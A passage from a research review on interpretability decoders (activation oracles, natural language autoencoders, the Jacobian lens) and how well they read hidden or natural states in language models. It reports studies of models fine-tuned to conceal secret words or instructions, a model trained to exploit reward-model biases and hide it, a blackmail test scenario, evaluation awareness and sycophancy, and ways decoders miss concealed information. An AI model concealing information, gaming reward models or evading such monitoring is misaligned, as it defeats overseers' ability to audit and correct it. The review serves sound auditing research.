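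The NLA mentioned planted concepts less often after a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, as judged by a language model. One likely reason is that a planted concept is unrelated to the text, so an NLA trained to keep its claims to the text is less likely to name it. If so, a decoder can get worse at reporting planted states without getting worse at reading natural ones.

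There is less evidence that training on isolated directions helps a decoder read natural activations. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding sparse autoencoder features to their oracle's training data, but the results were too mixed to justify the extra complexity.

### Results on states that models learned or formed themselves

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on four auditing tasks in which the answer appears nowhere in the text. The oracles read activations from fine-tuned models, though they had trained only on activations from the original models.

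Three of the tasks involve models that conceal information. In Taboo, twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B each give hints about a secret word but never output it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other versions of Gemma had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. The oracle identified the gender correctly 97% of the time, also ahead of earlier interpretability methods. A version of Llama-3.3-70B followed instructions that it received in encoded form and never revealed. The oracle scored 59% on this task, against 52% for the best interpretability method.

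The fourth task was to identify the topic of a model's fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. The oracle received the difference between activations from before and after fine-tuning, a kind of input it had never trained on. An auditing agent that used its answers scored 2 out of 5, the same as with an existing method that needs tuning for each task. A score of 2 means identifying the topic, and higher scores require noticing that something is wrong with the model. Since most of these models behaved normally outside their topic, 2 may have been the highest achievable score.

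The oracles matched or beat every interpretability baseline. On three of the four tasks, they also matched or beat the best baseline of any kind. On the fourth, one of the secret-keeping tasks, a method without access to activations did better by making the model continue a message that began with words like "The secret is".

These results support the view, because nobody added a vector to the activations. But a secret word is closer to a planted concept than to a complicated natural state. The correct answer is a single word, and the model has learned to make it relevant to the whole conversation. Narrow fine-tuning can also leave traces that are unusually easy to read, although the Taboo and gender models were trained on 90% ordinary chat data to try to limit this.

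Fraser-Taliente and colleagues devised five tests for NLAs in which they could predict what an activation should contain. One uses a transcript of about thirty multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marks the right option or always marks a wrong one, and the explanations have to show which. Scores on the tests improved during training for NLAs on three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on classification, so it had most of its classification ability before it began training on reconstruction. The researchers suggest that the information the explanations still miss might be absent from the activation or hard to verbalise, or that the test is noisy.

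A better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation. Bazzani and Mossing saw large improvements on all their tests in the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell on some tests, including one on maths problems and one on identifying the period in which a book was written. Some information that matters to an auditor may do little to help rebuild an activation.

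The closest thing to a test on a purely natural state examined whether a model recognises that researchers are evaluating it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled fifty tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if the explanation for any of them mentioned an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Opus never mentioned an evaluation in its written responses. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistically, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them. Nobody can observe what the model really represented, so this is evidence that the readings change in the right direction rather than that they are accurate.

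### The input-recovery objection

A decoder could pass many tests of this kind by recovering the target's input text from the activation and reasoning about that text, without reading anything the target computed from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests.

Li and colleagues make this objection in detail. They call information privileged if researchers can get it from a model's internals but not by prompting the model. Their first experiment uses questions like those in earlier decoder research, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. A Llama-3.1-8B decoder trained with Pan and colleagues' method averaged 64% across six categories, and so did the original Llama when given only the text and the question. With Ministral-8B, the decoder averaged 61% and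 the text-only model 68%. These questions therefore can't show that a decoder reads privileged information.

Next, they tested whether the activations contain enough of the text for this shortcut to work. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct texts from layer-15 activations. They then gave the reconstructed text, without any activations, to an ordinary Llama and asked the same questions, and it again averaged 64%. The reconstructions were less faithful when made from the activation of a single token.

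The most telling experiment involves invented people. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies that gave each person a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, then asked decoders about these people. They used three versions of the data:

- Where the attributes fitted the names in stereotypical ways, Pan and colleagues' type of decoder averaged 33% across the six attributes, and a text-only model 15%.
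- Where they had shuffled the attributes among people, the decoder averaged about 3.5%. It did better when they scored its answers against the original attributes, which the target had not learned.
- Where both the people and their attributes were fictional words, the decoder scored zero on every attribute, even though the target had learned the facts.

The decoder's scores rose to 15–33% when it was also trained on fictional biographies, similar to a linear probe's 18–38%. This version had at most ten possible answers per attribute, so guessing alone could account for 10% or more. The decoder also scored 12–45% when it had learned the facts but the target model had not. A faithful decoder should have scored close to zero, so at least some answers must have come from the decoder's own knowledge.

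This objection is about where the answers come from, and it doesn't show that natural activations are hard to read. To reconstruct a passage, a decoder must recover many words and their order, which is hard. Supporters of the inherited-machinery view can therefore count the reconstruction experiment as a success for information about the input. The experiments cast doubt on whether decoders do as well with information that the target adds, such as a learned fact or an inference about the user.

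### Evidence that decoders go beyond the text

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled biographies, using decoders with broader training. They gave the target only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the decoder about Maria's attributes. Decoders for three open models averaged about 14%, compared with about 5% for untrained copies of the targets, and the Claude Haiku 3.5 decoder reached 35%. Shuffling prevents a decoder from using stereotypes to guess attributes from a name, so the improvement is hard to explain by input recovery. The scores may be low partly because the activations for a name barely contain the facts. The targets themselves correctly answered over 80% of open questions about these people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%.

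Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) give the clearest reply in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to hide a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), and gave the copies identical prompts that contained none of these words. They then applied the original models' NLAs without retraining them. At positions where the text was the same for all three copies, the explanations named a copy's own secret word 12–25% of the time, and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. A decoder that only recovered the text could not have told the copies apart, so NLAs can read something beyond the input. However, the state tested was again a single hidden word.

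Bazzani and Mossing tested three attributes that nobody had trained into the target model, namely a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. They asked Qwen3-8B about each attribute in 32 phrasings. For almost every phrasing, it was more accurate when given NLA explanations of a few activations than when given the text, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found for simple facts. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a stronger model could use. The NLA may have recovered part of the text and inferred the attribute itself, because its warm start used summaries by a stronger Claude model, which may have taught it to comment on such attributes. Still, the explanations contained information that Qwen didn't report when it read the text.

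States that concern the target model's own processing are harder to decode. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether decoders reveal that a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The correct label was determined by rerunning the model without the hint. On both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, a linear probe found this information in the activation. The NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and a language model that read them could recover little about its effect. An activation oracle's answers were little better.

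Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found that neither longer training nor their changes to the NLA helped after the first 100 steps. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under a different prompt. Denamganaï's probe counts against this as a general explanation, although the models and test questions were different.

Decoders may also lose details of the text. In another experiment, Denamganaï asked a language model to pick the true account of a conversation from a set of alternatives that each changed one or two claims. A score of 0 matches the model's performance with unrelated evidence, and 100% is a perfect ranking. The model scored 92–100% with the transcript, but only 12% with NLA explanations for Qwen and about 25% with those for Gemma. Identifying which conversation an explanation came from was much easier,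 with scores of 58–74% for Qwen. The explanations therefore preserve the subject of a conversation much better than its details, which also limits what anyone could infer from their text.

The missing hint is evidence against the view that a decoder can read whatever its target represents, but it doesn't support the idea that complicated structure is the obstacle. If a linear probe can find the information, at least part of it lies along a single direction, which is the easiest form to read. The decoders had access to that direction and still left its content out of their answers.

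## The view that verbal format and reporting habits matter more

A decoder may omit information because the target model holds it in a form that language models don't normally put into words, much as many people use the grammar of their first language correctly but can't state its rules. The decoder may also have learned a habit in training, such as giving vague answers, that keeps the information out. If these are the main causes of failure, a state's geometry matters less than it seems to. A decoder could fail to report a clean direction but easily report a complicated combination of features because it has a familiar name.

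The case for verbal format rests mainly on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part of Claude's activations that the model can talk about, then tested what the rest does.

### The Jacobian lens

The researchers wanted to list the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. Suppose they change the activation at one layer and one token very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that token and all later ones. For very small changes, the effect is proportional to the change, so a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over many positions in a thousand texts:

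J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over texts and positions with t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. To read an activation h from layer ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own last step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The function norm rescales the vector, the matrix W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words.

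Averaging over many texts separates what an activation is about from what the model uses it for in a given text. In a question about how many legs a spider has, a direction for "spider" raises the probability of "eight". In most other texts it doesn't, so after averaging, the direction should mainly raise the probability of "spider".

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven". Neither number appeared in the output.

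### A small reportable part

The lens gives each vocabulary token its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors could make up almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in this set.

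The number of J-lens vectors active at once was estimated by adding vectors to a sum until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the typical number was about 25. These vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions explained.

The 25 vectors a lens ranks highest can represent far fewer than 25 ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read so far ranked in the lens's top 25 at one or more middle layers, and only one or two did at a single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them did after the first few words, including ones it hadn't reached yet. The model was apparently representing the category "animals" through many animal words at once.

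Claude's reports of a concept depend mostly on a small part of the activation, the J-space part. To show this, Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors with Lindsey's method, subtracting the average over 100 other concepts, and split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part typically had only 6–7% of the vector's squared length. They then asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced the representation of its choice with that of another item, for example soccer with rugby.

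Swapping pure J-lens vectors put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Swapping only the J-space parts of the concept vectors did so in 59%, and swapping only the remainders, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%. Even the remainders' effect seems to have depended on the J-space, since it disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed so that later layers couldn't copy the new concept into them. The results were similar when the researchers injected the two parts separately and asked the model about an injected thought.

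### What the rest of the activation does

Some of the variance outside the J-space carries information the model uses. A model that continues a text with lines of fixed width has to keep track of how long the current line is. On eleven such passages, Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place, but the J-lens showed almost no numbers. Swapping the J-lens vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break.

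When the researchers instead asked how long a line was, the lens output was full of numbers. For one passage the model answered "46", and the same swap changed its answer to "65". The model had been using the count all along, but the count appeared in the J-space only when the model had to talk or reason about it.

Information can also be in the J-space without the model relying on that copy of it. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made the model say that the passage was in French, and changed its example of an author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the text in fluent Spanish, so it must have been using information elsewhere in its activations to do that.

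Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Even the heaviest removal barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification or finding answers in a passage. Accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero, and translation and summarization dropped well below the level of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The J-space therefore matters for much more than self-report, but the model can still do a lot competently without it.

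### Why a planted word may be reportable by construction

The Jacobian lens finds the direction that makes a model more likely to say "bread". Lindsey's bread vector is recorded when the model is about to talk about bread, so it should contain some of the J-lens vector for "bread". If the bread vector has a length of 100 and 6.5% of its squared length is in the J-space, the reportable part, which identifies the concept, is only about 25 long, and the remainder is about 97.

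A natural state comes with no such guarantee. The line-length count had almost no J-space part while the model was writing, although the model needed the count to choose its line breaks. The J-space holds a modest share of the activation in both cases, but they differ in whether any of that share names the state the researcher is looking for.

This may also explain why Opus 4.1 noticed Lindsey's reversed vectors but gave unrelated words for them. The J-space doesn't allow negative weights, so a reversed bread vector may not contain any word for what it represents.

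All these experiments concern what Claude can report about itself. A decoder receives the whole activation, including the 90% or more outside the J-space, and training might teach it to read that part too. A decoder copied from the target starts with the target's way of turning activations into words, which is a reason to expect similar limits but doesn't prove them.

A high NLA reconstruction score doesn't show that the verbalizer read anything outside the J-space. If a description includes the word "bread", the reconstructor can fill in the part of the bread vector outside the J-space, because it normally occurs with the part inside. A direct test would be to plant the two parts of a concept vector separately, at equal strength, and see which one a decoder can name.

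### Doubts about the J-space

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written at Anthropic's invitation, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues largely accept that some representations have a special role in report and reasoning. They are less sure that the J-space captures these representations accurately.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but not all of them. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. Experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says may be because of experimenter error or because Qwen is a weaker model. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so this test gave little evidence that the model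 was reasoning through that concept.

Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there. One reason is that the lens has directions only for single tokens. Many models split "22" into two digits, for example, but probably still represent twenty-two as one quantity. Lenses for longer phrases may reduce this problem. Another reason is that a concept used by only one part of the network may have a direction specific to that part.

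The estimate of 25 active vectors could be too high or too low. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, suspect that it is too high as a count of concepts, because several words may describe facets of one object. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, point out that the estimate leaves out concepts without a token of their own. They also argue that the J-space may be a collection of separately useful representations rather than one unified system. The lens selects directions for their effects on later output, so it is not very surprising that they are influential.

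If the lens misses reportable concepts, some of the variance outside the J-space is reportable, and the gap between what a model represents and what it can report is smaller than the figures suggest. The swap experiments are less vulnerable to this objection because they show that, for concepts with common one-word names, what the lens leaves out contributes little to the model's reports. They don't show this for concepts that take a sentence to express.

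### Oracles that learn not to name a word

A decoder may not report information even when it is easy to put into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* demonstrates this with copies of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to play the secret-word game Taboo with one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative copies gave clues, while strict copies learned to refuse. The researchers then trained an oracle on each copy's activations, using the same questions that ordinary oracles train on. They expected that each oracle might become especially good at reading the copy it was trained on.

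Instead, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the exact hidden word in 93% of cases when cooperative copies gave hints. The table covers the cooperative copies fine-tuned only on the word game. "Neutral reply" means the researchers made the copy answer with a fixed phrase such as "I understand", so the text contained no clue.

| Activations used to train the oracle | Word named, hint | Word named, neutral reply |
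|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 68% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 4% |
| The copy under test | 35% | under 1% |

The paper describes the figures of 94%, 71% and 35% as averages over all types of prompt, but its detailed results show that they are for hints. With hints, the oracles were clearly worst at the word present throughout their own training. With neutral replies, training on any of the fine-tuned copies almost destroyed their ability to name hidden words. The damage therefore isn't confined to one word, although the paper emphasises the word-specific part.

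The researchers next checked whether the information was reaching the oracles. When the copies gave hints, linear probes on the oracles' late layers identified which of the five words was hidden with about 93% accuracy, almost the same as in the original oracle and well above the 20% expected by chance. But when the researchers converted the activations at one of these layers directly into word scores, "leaf" had a typical rank of 8,788 in the oracle trained on the leaf copy, compared with 3 in the original oracle.

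The researchers acknowledge that their probes on the target's activations may partly detect which fine-tuned copy an activation came from, rather than the word. The same could be true of the probes inside the oracles.

A more convincing test changed the oracle itself. Fine-tuning had added a small update to each of the oracle's 36 layers, and the researchers switched this update off in six layers at a time. Switching it off in layers 18 to 23 in the paper's numbering, roughly the third quarter of the network, made the hidden word 1.5 to 3 times more probable. For "wave", the probability rose from 0.13 to about 0.37. The oracle received the same activations as before, so the information must have been in them. The test used only 20 sets of activations per word, but the probability rose for all five words.

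They also trained a copy to hide both "leaf" and "moon" and had several oracles read the same activations. When this copy gave hints, the original oracle assigned "leaf" a probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The oracle trained on a leaf copy reduced "leaf" to 0.011 but "moon" only to 0.239. The one trained on a moon copy reduced "moon" to 0.143 and left "leaf" nearly unchanged at 0.069. Which word's probability fell by the larger proportion depended on the oracle's training, and a difference in how the target stored the two words can't explain that.

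The paper doesn't identify the exact mechanism. A plausible explanation is that the hidden word was present in all of an oracle's training activations but almost never helped to answer the questions, so the oracle learned to ignore it. If so, decoders may be bad at reporting anything that is constant across their training data, such as the target model's usual persona. Tests with planted concepts would probably not reveal this weakness, because the concepts change from trial to trial.

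### Generic and overconfident answers

Ordinary oracles also have reporting habits that hide information they have decoded. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) studied four oracles for Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each target model again played Taboo with one of 20 secret words. Combining the 20 words with 100 target prompts and three phrasings of the oracle question gave 6,000 samples for each oracle and method.

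The researchers first let the oracles answer freely. Then they used forced choice, in which they computed how probable the oracle found each of the 20 words as its answer and took the most probable one. This raised accuracy in every case:

| Oracle | Free answer | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |

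Guessing from the list would be right 5% of the time, so guessing can't explain most of the improvement. Almost all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or nothing. In a third to a half of these cases, the oracles picked the right word under forced choice. The researchers attribute this to generic words competing with the secret word for probability in a free answer, which a fixed list prevents. The 22% for Gemma-2-9B is close to the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues found with the same oracle, so their score probably understates how much the oracle could extract.

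Oracles also give vague answers outside this game. Torrielli and colleagues cite earlier tests on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-form answers were too generic to check.

The oracles' stated confidence didn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. After each answer, the researchers asked the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so an uninformative rating scores 50%. The four oracles scored between 40% and 53%. Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B's was more confident on average when it was wrong.

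However, the oracles did contain information about their reliability. Instead of letting the oracle write a reply, the researchers offered five labels from "very low" to "very high" and measured the probability of "very high", which scored 64–81%. Forced choice gave the best ranking, at 92–96%, and the more confident half of its answers was at least 90% correct for every oracle. Without a list of candidates, agreement among twenty sampled answers is a reasonable substitute. The problem is therefore mostly in what the oracles write about their confidence, as with ordinary chat models.

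The oracles trained to miss a word were often confident too. When the leaf copy gave hints, the oracle trained on it assigned a probability of 0.86 to its preferred answer but only 0.28 to "leaf". The original oracle assigned 0.80 to its preferred answer and 0.63 to "leaf". A researcher who checked only for uncertainty would have no reason to distrust the worse oracle.

Oracles might be able to read information before it reaches a form that the target can report, which would complicate the simplest version of the verbal-format view. Torrielli and colleagues found that the Gemma-2-9B oracle read secret words best from activations a quarter of the way through the target's layers. In Claude, the Jacobian lens shows little but noise that early. However, the models differ, and the lens may just work badly in early layers.

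### Separating reporting failures from geometry

An oracle reading a model that is hiding "leaf" might answer "secret" for several reasons. Stronger features may have overlapped with the leaf feature in superposition and masked it. The model may have encoded "leaf" in a nonlinear form that the oracle never learned to interpret. Or the oracle may have extracted "leaf" but given a higher probability to writing "secret". We can't tell which happened from the answer alone, even if it is confident, because overlapping features can also lead a decoder to a confident wrong answer, as in the pentagon example.

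Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the activation fixed and changing only how the oracle answers. If the oracle picks "leaf" from a list much more often than chance, the activation still contained the information and the oracle could extract it. Researchers can also use a differently trained oracle or switch off part of the oracle's fine-tuning, since both leave the activation unchanged. Asking the target model a new question does not separate the explanations, because it can change the activation itself, as the line-length experiment showed.

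A successful forced choice rules out a complete loss of information but not a partial one. Overlap with other features might weaken "leaf" enough that the decoder says "secret" when it can answer freely. Measuring that effect requires the reverse experiment, which varies only the structure of the state and keeps the decoder, the question and the state's strength the same.

Failure is harder to interpret. Forced choice still missed the word in at least half of the cases where the free answer had named no candidate. A probe trained on the target's activations can help explain these misses. If a linear probe finds the word, a nonlinear code can't be the whole explanation, and if only a nonlinear probe finds it, a nonlinear code becomes more likely. But the probe has to work on models it wasn't trained on. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, probes identified the hidden word with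 at least 98% accuracy even when the fine-tuned copies were answering unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?", while the oracles named it in essentially none of those cases. The probes may only have been distinguishing the fine-tuned copies from one another, in which case there was no active thought of the word for the oracles to read.

Forced choice also requires a list that contains the right answer. Researchers can easily provide one for a planted concept or a secret word, but for a natural state they first have to guess what the model might be representing.

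## States spread over features, tokens and layers

A decoder reads one activation, or several from chosen tokens and layers. If a state is spread over many features of one activation, the decoder still receives the whole state, because the activation is the sum of its features. If the state is spread over fifty tokens and the decoder reads one, it may receive only a small part of the state, however capable it is. A state spread over features should therefore be easier to decode than one spread over tokens or layers.

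It can still do some harm, depending on how a method reads the activation. Suppose a state of length a consists of n equally strong, perpendicular features. Each feature then has strength

a / √n

When a state is spread over n = 25 features, each is a fifth as strong as a single feature for the whole state. A method that checks one feature at a time finds 25 weak signals and may discard many of them as noise. If a method has learned the combined direction, it finds one signal of length a, as it would if the state had a single feature. A language-model decoder can learn combined directions, but perhaps only for combinations similar to those in its training data.

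### An audit of a model with a hidden motive

The closest thing to a test of this on a real model is an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

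An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigated this model. It could talk to the model and, in some setups, search its training data or use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just list odd behaviours.

The NLA and the sparse autoencoder were both trained on generic text that didn't include the invented documents, and they read the same layer, just before the middle of the model. With the NLA, agents could find the root cause even without access to the training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help them in any setup. It showed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. The NLA's explanations described the same behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases, and some named the Oxford study.

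The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases the agents found, so its main contribution was connecting those biases. It also gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, because searching for "reward model" turned up the invented documents almost immediately.

The audit shows that an NLA can name a concept that a sparse autoencoder shows only in pieces, but the model itself may not have stored it that way. Earlier researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias at about this layer, and agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model. The concept may therefore have had its own direction, and the generic sparse autoencoder may have lacked a feature for it.

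The NLA might also have supplied the concept from its own weights. It started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained the invented study, and it could have detected only a chocolate recipe in the activation and generated the rest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training elicited knowledge already in the model. They also acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led a verbalizer to a particular statement, so the audit can't confirm that the NLA combined several features.

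### Concepts that take several tokens to name

A concept can look distributed just because its name has several tokens. The Jacobian lens scores single tokens, so it may show only "black" when a model is representing a black hole. Gurnee and colleagues built two extensions for this problem. Template Lens makes a direction for every concept on a list written in advance. Oracle Lens works without a list, using additional models trained to generate a phrase from an activation and to reconstruct a representation from the phrase. This makes it similar to an NLA, but it takes more work to prepare than an ordinary lens.

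In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) propose Concept Lens, a method that needs less compute. It takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens, such as "black", and has the model complete each one into a phrase, with the original text as context. To get a vector for each phrase, it asks the model to remember the phrase, follows this with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and averages the activations on that sentence after subtracting their usual values. It then ranks the phrases by how closely their vectors match the direction of the original activation.

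The researchers compared Template Lens and Concept Lens on 2,400 incomplete sentences that each point to an unstated concept. For example, to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, a model has to identify the object as a black hole. A lens succeeded if it ranked the concept in its top ten at any layer within a band of middle layers. Template Lens succeeded on an average of 21.7% of sentences across five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Concept Lens averaged 36.6% when it started from the Jacobian lens and 54.5% when it started from another token-level lens, R-lens.

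Most failures came from not finding the right phrase to test. When Gong and colleagues added the correct concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of sentences, depending on the model and lens, compared with 23.1–61.9% for the full method. The activation therefore usually contained enough information to recognise the concept once it was among the candidates. Oracles improved similarly under forced choice. However, the model has access to the original text when it generates phrases, so some of the full method's successes depend on the text as well as the activation.

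Another experiment suggests that a model combines the parts of a name into one direction. The researchers took 500 words that are normally single tokens and split each into two, for example "air" and "port". Concept Lens made a vector from the two parts, and this vector picked out the original word's lens direction from all 500 in 98.0–99.8% of cases. Averaging the directions of the two parts did so in only 23–67%. The whole word's direction is therefore more than a mixture of its parts, and a decoder doesn't have to piece "airport" together from "air" and "port".

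Concept Lens can also pick up states that would be hard to plant as a single word. A model answered that Noor was the youngest in both versions of a puzzle, one consistent and one with contradictory statements. The lens showed "youngest person" for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one. This is only one example, but the state arose naturally, has no one-word name, and was not apparent from the final answer.

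### Evaluation awareness in fifty tokens

Spreading a state over tokens is more of a problem for NLAs, which read one activation at a time. To measure Opus 4.6's evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled fifty tokens per response and counted a response as showing awareness if the explanations mentioned it even once. The grader that judged the explanations agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples.

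This method fell short on a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail. In the test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 said that it suspected a test more often than the NLA showed awareness, although one would expect it to represent at least the suspicions that it voiced. The researchers point out that the responses were thousands of tokens long and the spoken suspicion took up a small part of them. If it occupied 30 tokens out of 3,000, for example, the probability of sampling at least one of them would be

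1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%

Sampling can't be the whole reason, because the NLA's explanations didn't mention awareness even at tokens right next to the spoken suspicion. Either the state was confined to very few tokens or the NLA missed it at tokens that did carry it, but the result doesn't show which.

The measured rate also depends on the number of tokens sampled, because each additional token gives another chance to find a mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

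### Signals concentrated in a few tokens

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found that models spread concepts over tokens very unevenly. They used texts and images already marked to show where a concept appears, such as joy in a passage or a car in a photograph. For each token, they measured how far the activation extends along the concept's direction. In one set of images, even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens inside the marked regions scored higher than 98% of tokens without the concept, and the rest scored much like the background.

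The researchers then tested different ways of choosing or combining tokens to detect whether a text contained a concept. The table gives results for a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on three text datasets. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases that are found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Random token | Last token | Average over tokens | Strongest tokens |
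|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Including tokens beyond the top 5–10% of those in the marked parts made detection worse, because averaging in tokens that don't carry a concept weakens its signal more than it reduces the noise. As a rough example, if one token in fifty carries the concept and the other 49 carry only independent noise, averaging divides the signal by 50 but the noise by only about 7 (√50). The concept is then about seven times harder to detect than in the one token that carries it. If all fifty tokens carry it equally, averaging makes it about seven times easier to detect than in a single token.

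Goldberg and colleagues attribute the unevenness to attention heads that look for a concept and write more of it wherever they find it. If sᵢ is the concept's strength at token i, their simplified model of one such head is

sᵢ(next layer) = sᵢ + λ · Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ, with αᵢⱼ proportional to exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ)

The weights αᵢⱼ, which sum to 1 for each i, measure how much token i attends to token j. The positive constants γ and λ set how selectively the head attends and how much it writes. If two of ten tokens have strengths 1 and 0.5 and the other eight have strength 0, then with γ = 2 and λ = 1, one layer changes these strengths to about 1.48, 0.79 and 0.15. The gap between the top two tokens grows by 39%, and the gap between the second token and the rest by 27%, so the strongest token differs more from the others. In the model, the strongest tokens would eventually become similar to each other again,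 but the researchers argue that real networks have too few layers for this to happen.

These experiments used simple linear readings, and a language-model decoder might detect weaker signals. But both methods require choosing which token to read. Planting a concept avoids this problem because the experimenter knows which tokens carry the concept.

### Pooling information from several tokens

Activation oracles can read several tokens at once. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, or give up on a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last token's activation and 2.10 when given activations from the last 50 tokens. It needed about 20 tokens to match Qwen3-8B answering from the full text, and with 50 it did better. It also invented details less often as it received more activations, roughly in proportion to their number.

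Part of this improvement may come from the oracle recovering the input text, which more activations would make easier. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) raises this objection to oracles. Still, the oracle with 50 tokens beat a model that had the full text, so text recovery is unlikely to explain the whole result. A score of 2.10 out of 5 is also low.

The same paper finds that oracles give vague answers on safety-relevant tasks and invent details when researchers press for specifics. This could mean that natural states are too spread out to read, but some poor scores have a simpler cause. On a test for sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, Bauer and colleagues' original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. When they instead compared the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and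 "No", it ranked a sycophantic response above an ordinary one 83% of the time, so it had read some useful information from the activations.

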